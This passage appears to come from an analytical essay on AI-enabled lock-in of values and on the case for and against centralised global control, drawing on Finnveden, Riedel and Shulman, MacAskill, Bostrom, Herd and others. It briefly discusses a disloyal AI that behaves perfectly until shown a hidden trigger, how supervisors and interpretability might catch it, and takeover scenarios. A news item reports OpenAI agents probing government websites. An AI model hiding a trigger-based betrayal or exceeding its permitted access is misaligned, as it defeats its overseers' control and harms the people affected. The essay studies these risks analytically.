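A perfect record of a regime's rules has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, puts the AGI in charge of automated soldiers and police, and stores copies of the original system. If the power later suspects that the working systems have changed, it can run an original copy and compare them. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever its justices disagreed about what the two had meant.

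Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how such a regime might handle a case that the constitution didn't clearly cover. An AI system that met such a case would refer it to a central authority. The authority would start up several fresh copies of the preserved mind and present the case to each one in a different way, with the arguments in a different order. The copies could then discuss it and vote. If they couldn't agree, a cautious regime could choose an option that was safe but not ideal.

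The regime would also have to stop its ordinary AI workers from changing as they learned. It could reset them often or test them in simulated crises. Workers that needed long experience could have supervisors with less experience, which would have had fewer opportunities to change. These supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block anything obviously dangerous.

Some situations are impossible to simulate. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be beyond any existing computer. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two factors of a particular number, and testers who didn't know the factors couldn't include them in a test. The regime would need to find the plan by examining the system's internal computations. Nobody knows how well this will work on future AI, though Finnveden, Riedel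 and Shulman think a regime willing to pay for it would probably succeed.

The regime would also need a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. No adequate solution exists. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version, since it could make do with AI of roughly human ability and ban more capable systems that it couldn't control. It could also accept AI whose values were only close to its own. If people fail to solve even this version but keep building more powerful AI, they expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge, which would prevent this kind of regime but might not leave people free.

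### Removing what ended earlier regimes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the short lives of past regimes are weak evidence about how long future ones could last, because technology could remove most of what ended the earlier ones. Several of their arguments apply only to a regime that already has no serious rivals.

| What ended earlier regimes | Why it might stop mattering | Must the regime dominate first? |
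|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies, or the example of richer and freer countries | Nobody is left outside the regime | Yes, worldwide |
| Ageing leaders and their heirs | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | No |
| Disloyal soldiers and officials | Loyal AI systems do their work | No |
| Popular revolt | The regime's AI systems far outmatch the population | Yes, at home |
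| New technology that favours other values | The regime is too far ahead for it to matter, or nothing important is left to invent | Yes, unless invention has ended |
| Natural disasters | The regime has copies in many places and power that doesn't depend on sunlight | No |

Removing only one of these causes may achieve little. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer if he had never aged. Most dictators lose power in some other way before ageing ends their rule. Ageing would matter much more for a dictator whose AI guards had removed the other dangers.

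A regime can keep a technology from spreading much more easily if no outsider can arrive with a better version. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted firearms heavily during two centuries of near-isolation, though historians disagree about how far guns disappeared. The government began to rearm when an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at first. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together could perform roughly as many calculations as a human brain, or more. Having one AI watch each of eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world economy produces now. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. Even at the slowest rate, the bill would fall to about $20 trillion a year in twenty years, and AGI might make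 the world much richer in the meantime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant regime would need far less surveillance than this.

### Whether lock-in needs a dominant power

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make some societies stable for billions of years. He called the claim about stability one of the weakest points in his case because he had not worked it out thoroughly. Robin Hanson had objected that a government with complete control over its own society could still face attack from outside. He argued that rivals would have to keep changing to compete, and none could preserve values that made it weaker without falling behind.

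Karnofsky accepted that technology was less likely to remove military competition than any other source of change. He suggested it might end anyway if attacks became too risky or expensive. He also thought endless competition could have a predictable result, since the most ambitious and hardest-working beings might eventually fill the galaxy. The future would then be largely settled without anyone choosing it. This is a reasonable answer to whether this century could decide the long-run future, but it doesn't help a ruler who wants to preserve particular values.

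MacAskill describes ways to preserve values without a single dominant power. A country could lock in its own constitution and survive alongside others if defence stayed much easier than attack. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse suggest that rival countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, or have AI systems enforce it. Such a treaty might bind both countries even if they came to regret it. But each would first need to check that the other's AI had the agreed goals, which requires much better tools for understanding AI than exist now.

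A reader of MacAskill's Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether values would persist if several AI institutions had conflicting ones. If none of them could conquer another, each might keep its own values indefinitely. If attack were easier than defence, they would again face the competition that Hanson described. Defence has never stayed easier than attack for long. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage, but new weapons later overcame it.

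A country might instead become dominant by getting far enough ahead. In a November 2026 podcast episode from Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the United States could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American systems or striking launch sites. The two also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it. As with the American nuclear monopoly, a large lead would become dominance only if the country leading was willing to use it.

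Distance makes a shared set of values harder to maintain, even for a power with no rivals. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a discussion of MacAskill's paper, doubted that star systems could stay in close enough contact to stop their cultures from growing apart. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think they wouldn't need to stay in contact. Every expedition could carry an identical, error-corrected copy of the values and a procedure for settling any differences if two settlements later met. This depends on each settlement being extremely reliable at preserving the values by itself. If each of 1,000 settlements had a 1% chance of changing its values, about ten would do so, and the nearest settlement that had kept the original values might not find out for years.

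### Whether the values would keep their meaning

A perfect copy of the values might still not be enough, because AI systems have to learn to be useful, and learning could change their values. If a system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never altered, the regime could protect the file. But people's values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that change with experience, and AI systems may be similar. When a reader asked which kind of system the paper assumed, Finnveden said he had mostly imagined the harder case, in which goals and learning can't be separated. The resets, supervisors and fresh judges are meant for that case.

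A fresh judge still has to learn about a case before deciding it, and the more the world has changed, the more there is to learn. MacAskill's two ghosts, Madison and Hamilton, disagreed about the Constitution less than four years after the convention that drafted it. In 1791 Madison told Congress that it did not allow a national bank, while Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816 Madison, as president, signed a law creating a second national bank, and justified his change of position partly by the country's long acceptance of the first. A regime that revived both men exactly as they had been in 1787 might still get two answers. It would also have to decide whether Madison had drifted from his principles by 1816 or had learned something.

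Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the difference between drift and learning depends on what the original goal was. They suggest looking for warning signs. A fresh copy of the mind might be shocked by a fair summary of what a more experienced copy now wants, or judges might reach different verdicts just because they heard the same arguments in a different order. These signs would reveal many problems, but they wouldn't help the regime decide what to do when the founders had no view.

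Suppose a regime has promised to preserve democracy, and its citizens later become able to make digital copies of themselves. Giving every copy a vote would let whoever copies fastest win the election, but letting only the originals vote would leave millions of people who are just like citizens without a say. The regime could ask the preserved founders what to do, accept the majority's answer and enforce it for a million years. The answer would be stable, but it would be odd to say it represented the founders' values if it depended on which argument they heard first.

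The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in a comment on Forethought's paper. He imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AI systems accept it because of a flaw in how they reason, and they start producing something other than pleasure. Even a civilisation that tried to ban dangerous reasoning might not recognise this argument as dangerous.

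Copying doesn't protect against a shared flaw. If 31 independent judges each had a 10% chance of believing a bad argument, the chance that most of them would believe it is about one in 150 million. If they were copies with the same weakness, the chance could be as high as 10%. Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review each argument. But he said the reliability of the result was an open question for any civilisation that kept thinking about its values.

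The regime would also struggle to find out whether its AI systems were reliable enough. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it could tolerate a yearly risk of failure of only about one in 1.4 million. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk was that low, engineers would need to observe about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure. A thousand simulated regimes running a thousand times faster than real time could provide that much operation in just over four years. However, the simulations would contain only situations that somebody had thought to include, and a real regime would eventually meet others.

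### Stopping inquiry

A regime could avoid new situations by preventing change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime sufficiently afraid of its values drifting could forbid philosophical investigation and, in the extreme case, halt technological and social change altogether. Its values might be incoherent, but the restrictions would stop people from examining them long enough to notice. If honest moral inquiry tends to lead everyone to similar conclusions, only regimes that refused to inquire could keep very different values permanently.

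A regime with rivals could not safely halt technological progress, because the rivals would soon have better weapons. Even without rivals, it would have to face every danger of the next million years with the knowledge it had when it stopped. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that a regime which halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. That danger is at least hundreds of millions of years away, so it hardly weakens their claim about a million years. A hidden fault in the regime's AI would be a nearer danger, and finding and repairing it might require the research that the regime had banned.

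To keep people ignorant of an idea, a regime would also need censors who understood it well enough to recognise it, and those censors might be persuaded by it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose using weak AI systems that can detect a troublesome argument without being able to follow it. This might work for arguments the regime already knew, but Dai's example suggests that it would often fail for new ones.

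### Lasting effects without a permanent regime

MacAskill is mainly concerned with whether events this century could affect the value of the future for as long as civilisation lasts, which he calls persistent path-dependence. He is less concerned with whether any particular regime survives. If the United States or China became dominant after building superintelligence, its government might change many times over the following million years, but the future could still be better or worse, on average, because that country had prevailed. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on lock-in by the founder of Formation Research, also suggests that MacAskill's term may be more precise than "lock-in".

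Some of the mechanisms MacAskill describes need no enforcement. Rulers who could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, could create a population that sincerely supported them and didn't need to be watched. People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and others might do the same with their political views because their friends expected it. Even without a dictator, a generation that designed its successors to share its moral views could end the process by which younger people correct the mistakes of older ones.

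MacAskill also thinks a regime could start with modest protection and improve it over time. A government might be confident of lasting ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period was twice as long as the one before, 17 periods would total more than a million years, and a regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have about a 42% chance of surviving them all. If every period lasted only ten years, with the same 95% chance of surviving each, its chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero.

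The doubling therefore matters more than the government's initial strength. To keep a 95% chance of surviving each longer period, the government would have to halve its yearly risk each time, reaching about one in 13 million in the last. No earlier state is known to have done anything similar, and the studies of empires found no sign that an empire's risk fell towards zero with age. AI might make it possible to keep reducing the risk, but a ruler who had survived ten years couldn't assume it would.

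### Feasible, likely and desirable

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly claim that extremely stable institutions will become feasible. They think it more than 50% likely that a society could be made stable for trillions of years, leaving aside encounters with aliens, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. The case that information can be preserved seems very strong, but the case that AI systems will go on applying it correctly is much weaker, because it depends on tools that nobody has built and on questions that the preserved minds may answer differently.

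Whether anyone will create such a regime is a separate question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within 5,000 years is about 99%. But the yearly chance might not stay fixed. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total chance over all time would be only about 18%. They reply that a society that had become so unlikely to lock anything in would already have made its refusal to do so stable.

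MacAskill expects attempts at lock-in because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves and suppress rival beliefs. Longer lives would also give them a selfish reason to secure the distant future. In August 2025 he thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI would begin to accelerate its own development explosively within ten years. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. These are personal judgements, and they depend heavily on AI progressing as quickly as he expects. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more cautious, and accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders couldn't change.

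A lasting regime could be good or bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability may be necessary to protect basic rights, or to stop a worse regime from locking itself in. An institution could be stable against everything except changes made in ways that people had endorsed in advance, such as by a vote. Some methods of keeping a regime stable could also be terrible in themselves. If the AI systems involved can suffer, repeatedly resetting and interrogating them might be a moral catastrophe whatever values the regime served.

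If AI systems can be made reliably loyal, a regime could escape several of the limits that ended earlier ones. The ruler would no longer depend on generals or workers, and his successors could consult his preserved mind instead of guessing what he had wanted. Hayek's knowledge problem would not be much of a threat either, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that loyal AI systems could trade with each other in markets if the regime needed prices. The argument is much weaker on rival states, because it explains how a power that already dominated the world could stay dominant but mostly assumes that one could reach that position. It also leaves open whether an AI system that had followed its founders' values for a thousand years would still understand those values in the same way.

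## The case for centralised control

Some writers think the world may need a much stronger centre than it has ever had, even at the risk of creating the kind of lasting regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. A strong centre might stop a few people from destroying civilisation, and it might stop competition from pushing everyone into a future that nobody wants. One recent essay adds that a ruler with nothing to fear might govern well. These arguments require the centre to be strong in different ways, so they depend on different limits on its power being distant.

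### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one by luck, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn.

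Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a kilotonne of TNT costs about $50,000, and that one large American bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne.

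Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. Stopping technological development everywhere is unrealistic, and would be a catastrophe in itself.
3. Secrecy, deterrence and attempts to change people's motives would give only partial protection.
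4. Extremely effective policing within states, together with strong global governance, would protect against most of the dangers.
5. The world therefore has a reason to build both.

The first premise is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis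 is false, but doesn't claim it is true. He mostly sets aside the dangers of surveillance and world government, and doesn't claim that his conclusion outweighs them.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange" matter | More caution |
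| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear forces that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance with ordinary enforcement |

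Central control does least about Type 0, because a world government could make the same mistake as anyone else.

### What the police would have to catch

Type 1 vulnerabilities would require the most control from a central authority. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy and could not be deterred. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could kill a million others, police who stopped 99% of them would still let through 80 attacks, which would kill 80 million people. That would be about as bad as the Second World War, but it is 1% of humanity, far below Bostrom's threshold. If any one of the 8,000 could kill everybody, stopping 99% would be useless. To keep the chance of a single success below 1%, the police could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

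Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. He treats a weapon that lets one person kill a million people as roughly as likely as one that lets them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four powers of ten, while halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten. It would therefore prevent disaster in about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of cases.

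Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI interprets what they are doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and can ask for an explanation or send a drone. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

Telling plotters from everyone else could be harder than paying for the cameras. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, officers would have to check eight million false alarms to find 8,000 plotters. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, and the system would still have to clear all but one in 10,000 innocent people.

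Several limits on power would therefore have to be loose at once. The authorities would have to recognise preparations for a kind of attack that nobody had tried before. They would need trustworthy officers, since a plotter among them could hide his own work. People would have to keep wearing the tags, and no country could opt out. In Bostrom's view, a state that refused to police a sufficiently deadly technology, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone else much as a failed state does when it shelters terrorists.

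In other respects the centre could be quite weak. It would have to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation, so it could leave taxes and schools to others. It wouldn't have to be a world government, since one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough for this argument. But Bostrom thinks the centre might have to exist in advance, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger might turn a laboratory's published result into instructions for mass murder within days.

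### Doubts about the vulnerable world

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess. A group that uses terror to win territory has little reason to use a weapon that would kill its own supporters, and governments can sometimes bargain with such a group. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they also need skill and materials, but the argument requires only a few of them. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, whom the airline considered fit to fly, deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Even a carefully screened profession contains a few people willing to kill strangers and die, although that is far from wanting to kill everyone.

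Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but objects to treating it as a yes-or-no question. He places vulnerable and "friendly" worlds at the ends of a continuum, because the danger of a technology depends on the other technologies, institutions and laws around it. Fire, for example, does much less harm where people have fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understood the chemistry, any of them might be able to burn everything with a little oxygen and a spark. Nielsen hasn't done detailed calculations, but the example makes it easier to believe that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it.

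If vulnerability is a matter of degree, modest measures can reduce it, and we need not choose between today's world and the freedom tag. Bostrom himself recommends starting with partial measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. This would require much less power than watching everyone, though it would protect against only some black balls.

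Surveillance might also give its operators less power than people assume. Nielsen proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties give permission, and that shows each official no more than they need. Nobody has built such a system at the scale required. If it worked, a central authority could stop a plot without being able to run everyone's lives.

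### When nobody chooses the future

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gave an example of destructive competition in *Meditations on Moloch*. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes the water, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution. Every owner has the same incentive, so without an enforced agreement, they could all end up earning nothing.

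Alexander thought that competition would eventually destroy everything people value unless something had power over all the competitors, and he hoped for a superintelligence with human values. Bostrom had made a related argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He feared that competition between future minds might eliminate anything that gave no competitive advantage, such as play, art or even consciousness, and argued that controlling this process would require a singleton.

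Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, works out the conditions under which people could escape. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Groups that adopt the most competitive practices tend to displace those that don't.
2. These practices may lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen.
3. People can refuse them and survive only if there is a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or a strong advantage for defence.
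4. If none of these exists, competition will therefore determine the future.

Farming may have spread this way. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers. No one decided that humanity should live like this, and no one at the time could have organised a worldwide refusal to farm.

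If $G$ is a world government, $C$ strong coordination and $D$ a strong defensive advantage, then anyone who accepts the argument should give an unchosen future a probability of at least

$$P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }C \mid \text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D \mid \text{no }G,\text{ no }C),$$

provided that humanity survives and uncontrolled AI doesn't seize power first. Someone who put these at 60%, 50% and 70% would get 21%. Assadi offers no figure of his own. He argues that a person would need to be very confident about at least one of the three ways out to dismiss the danger.

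Preventing this kind of future requires less surveillance than stopping Type 1 attacks, because competition usually works slowly. If two groups started at the same size and one grew 0.1% a year faster, it would be less than three times as large as the other after 1,000 years, but about 22,000 times as large after 10,000. A government could overlook the faster growth for centuries and still have time to act. The limits that matter most for this argument are time and distance. The government would have to last, and as Assadi notes, a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have controlled only a tiny part of the time during which the Earth can support life. The government would also have to control colonists around other stars or stop them from leaving.

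People sometimes ignore competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes their economies less competitive. He suspects they can do this only for now, because most people live well above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to take over. If growth and invention slowed, the pressure could return.

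Even so, an unchosen future might not be bad. Competition largely produced the present world, which contains many good things, and a world government could choose something terrible. A world government is also only one of Assadi's three ways out. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States can't watch each other's laboratories as easily as fishers can see who is in the wrong spot, but Alexander's farm owners may not need a ruler if they can check each other's filters.

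### A ruler with nothing to fear

Bostrom treats the power of a strong centre as a danger that people might have to accept. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that absolute power could improve a person who controls an obedient artificial superintelligence and has no rivals.

Herd assumes that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm. He thinks past rulers did most of their harm because they were competing, because their advisers misled them or because they wanted what other people had. He also assumes that a superintelligence would remove these causes by keeping the ruler safe, telling him the truth and letting him be generous while giving up almost nothing. He concludes that such a ruler would probably govern well and become a better person over decades or centuries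 of reflection. Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10%, but says he is very uncertain.

His historical evidence is thin. He argues that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for money, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin, but he says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models. He also mentions a Soviet official in Ryazan who promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that later output collapsed. The Ryazan case shows that rulers can do harm through bad information, as Mao did in 1959, but not that a well-informed ruler would be kind.

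This argument requires a more powerful central ruler than the other two. He must have loyal agents, harmless subjects and rivals, reliable information and a way to avoid death. Meeting only some of these conditions could make him worse. A dictator with fairly reliable AI guards might be far more powerful than Stalin and still have reason to fear his colleagues. Herd himself thinks competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and anyone who became absolutely secure would probably have to win that competition first.

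Most of the deaths Stalin was responsible for came after he had defeated his main rivals in the party. Herd could fairly reply that Stalin still feared plots and war, so he was never secure in the relevant sense. But that would also mean the theory can't be tested against any ruler in history. One commenter compared the essay to a claim that real dictatorship has never been tried.

The same commenter objected that a decent person doesn't hurt others even when he would gain a little by it. Herd answered that a ruler with a superintelligence would have nothing to gain from hurting people. But some things rulers want, such as admiration or obedience, can come only from other people, and no amount of wealth would remove the temptation to force people to provide them. Herd includes a desire for adulation among the risks he lists.

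A ruler might also never try to improve morally. In the companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a commenter doubts that most people would think to ask a superintelligence for help with their moral growth, and suspects that Herd assumes a small, constant chance each day that the ruler will ask. If that daily chance were one in 10,000, the ruler would have an even chance of asking within 19 years. But if the daily chance halved every five years as he settled into his habits, the chance that he would ever ask would be about 31%.

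### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

States have already restrained some dangerous technologies almost worldwide without a world government. After the Baruch Plan failed, they settled for a weaker arrangement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans.

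| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | About 190 countries, but not India, Israel or Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Every member of the United Nations |
| Result | Nine countries have nuclear weapons | Countries have phased out about 99% of the banned chemicals |
| Known cheating | Inspectors' governing board has found six countries in breach | Emissions of one CFC rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012 |
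| What made control easier | Bomb material is hard to produce | Few companies made CFCs, and they found substitutes |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, so today's total of nine is a considerable achievement. The six countries found in breach are about 3% of those that joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. However, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while passing regular inspections, and the world discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A failure rate of 3% was survivable because making a bomb took a state years, and other states could usually deter or stop it. The same rate would be disastrous if people could make bombs from glass and batteries, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

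The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors have little power of their own. Assadi notes that the agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from those it believes are seeking a bomb. Powerful states have applied most of the pressure. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s, when both depended on it for protection. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. This is far from control by a single ruler, but the states involved are not equals.

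The treaty has done less about the weapons that already existed. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which is still enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom takes states' failure to get rid of them after decades of obvious danger as evidence that states can't be relied on to solve such problems in time.

The Montreal Protocol worked much better, with less coercion. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to support a phase-out as it developed substitutes. Richer countries paid poorer ones more than $4 billion to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. When Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although official production was close to zero, other researchers traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. China cracked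 down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

Scientists took about six years to expose this cheating, but the delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly. Ozone depletion was a Type 2b problem, and a fairly easy one. Bostrom points out that if CFCs had been far more useful to industry and had had dramatic delayed effects on the climate, countries might have given them up too late. The two treaties therefore count against the claim that only a world government can restrain competition. They offer little reassurance about Type 1, where the weapon might need no rare material and a single failure could be catastrophic.

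### The 2026 calls to pace AI

AI companies are now discussing restraint without a treaty or a common ruler, but competition has already weakened one promise of restraint. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An owner in Alexander's lake would make the same calculation about whether to run his filter.

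In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

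Later that month, six companies, including these three, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The United States and China also agreed to talk about AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

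Companies can bear some delay. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed American government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). But OpenAI was responding to its own failures and could resume when it chose. Slowing down under an agreement is harder, because a company has to trust that its rivals are slowing down too.

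Some of the conditions that helped with nuclear weapons and CFCs also apply to AI. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and they need large numbers of specialised chips. But nothing easily replaces the advantage of being ahead, and a forbidden training run can look much like permitted computing. Software for checking compliance can also be written to give false results. In 2015 a programming contest invited entrants to write warhead-inspection code that looked innocent but secretly favoured one side. The winning program, which Assadi describes, let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Amodei's evaluators could help if they had enough access and companies couldn't choose what they saw.

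Herd is confident in secure rulers, but he would still prefer a slowdown or pause to giving one person a superintelligence. He favours concentrated power mainly because he doubts that a slowdown will happen and thinks letting many people control such systems would be more dangerous.

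## The case against centralised control

Seth Herd expects a ruler with nothing to fear to be kind. Some critics of centralised control think such a ruler would more likely be a tyrant whom nobody could ever remove. Others doubt that anyone could govern the whole world well enough to save it, or to enslave it for long. Both groups oppose a world government, but the first thinks it might meet no practical limits on its power that mattered, while the second thinks it would run into such limits almost at once.

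### The same mistake everywhere

In August 1948, with Stalin's support, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had genetics banned in the Soviet Union. He believed that plants could pass on characteristics they had acquired from their surroundings. When he lost his influence in the mid-1960s, Soviet biologists could catch up by reading what foreigners had discovered in the meantime, including the structure of DNA. If Stalin had governed the whole world, there would have been no foreign research to learn from.

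The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a general version of this objection in *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the Cato Institute. He favours free trade and nearly open borders, so his objection is not a nationalist one. He argues that a world government would have to impose the same policies on very different peoples, or there would be little point in having one. It would have no need to compete for investment and workers and no more successful neighbour to copy, and people it harmed could not emigrate. He considers elections a poor substitute for these checks. One vote almost never changes a result, so few voters take the trouble to learn about policy even in their own country. Scheidel's account of divided Europe is a historical version of the same argument.

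Whether division makes people safer depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads. Suppose each of five independent governments has a 10% chance of making a disastrous mistake. If the damage stays inside the borders of the government that caused it, the chance that all five suffer a disaster is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, compared with 10% under a single government. But if any one government's mistake would destroy everyone, the chance of destruction is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, and a single government would be much safer. The damage from Lysenko's ban was local, but the damage from an accident with an engineered plague might not be, and that risk is the best answer a defender of central authority can give to Somin.

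Defenders can also reply that a central government could let its regions experiment. China's leaders opened Shenzhen to foreign investment in 1980 and later extended the policies that had worked there. But Shenzhen is an awkward example for defenders, because the prosperity of neighbouring Hong Kong, then under British rule, had already shown China's leaders how much richer the mainland could be. Somin concedes that a world government might give people more choice about where to live, by removing national barriers to migration. He doubts that it would, and he expects federal limits on its power to weaken over time, as they have in the United States, Canada and Australia.

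### Protection that might not protect

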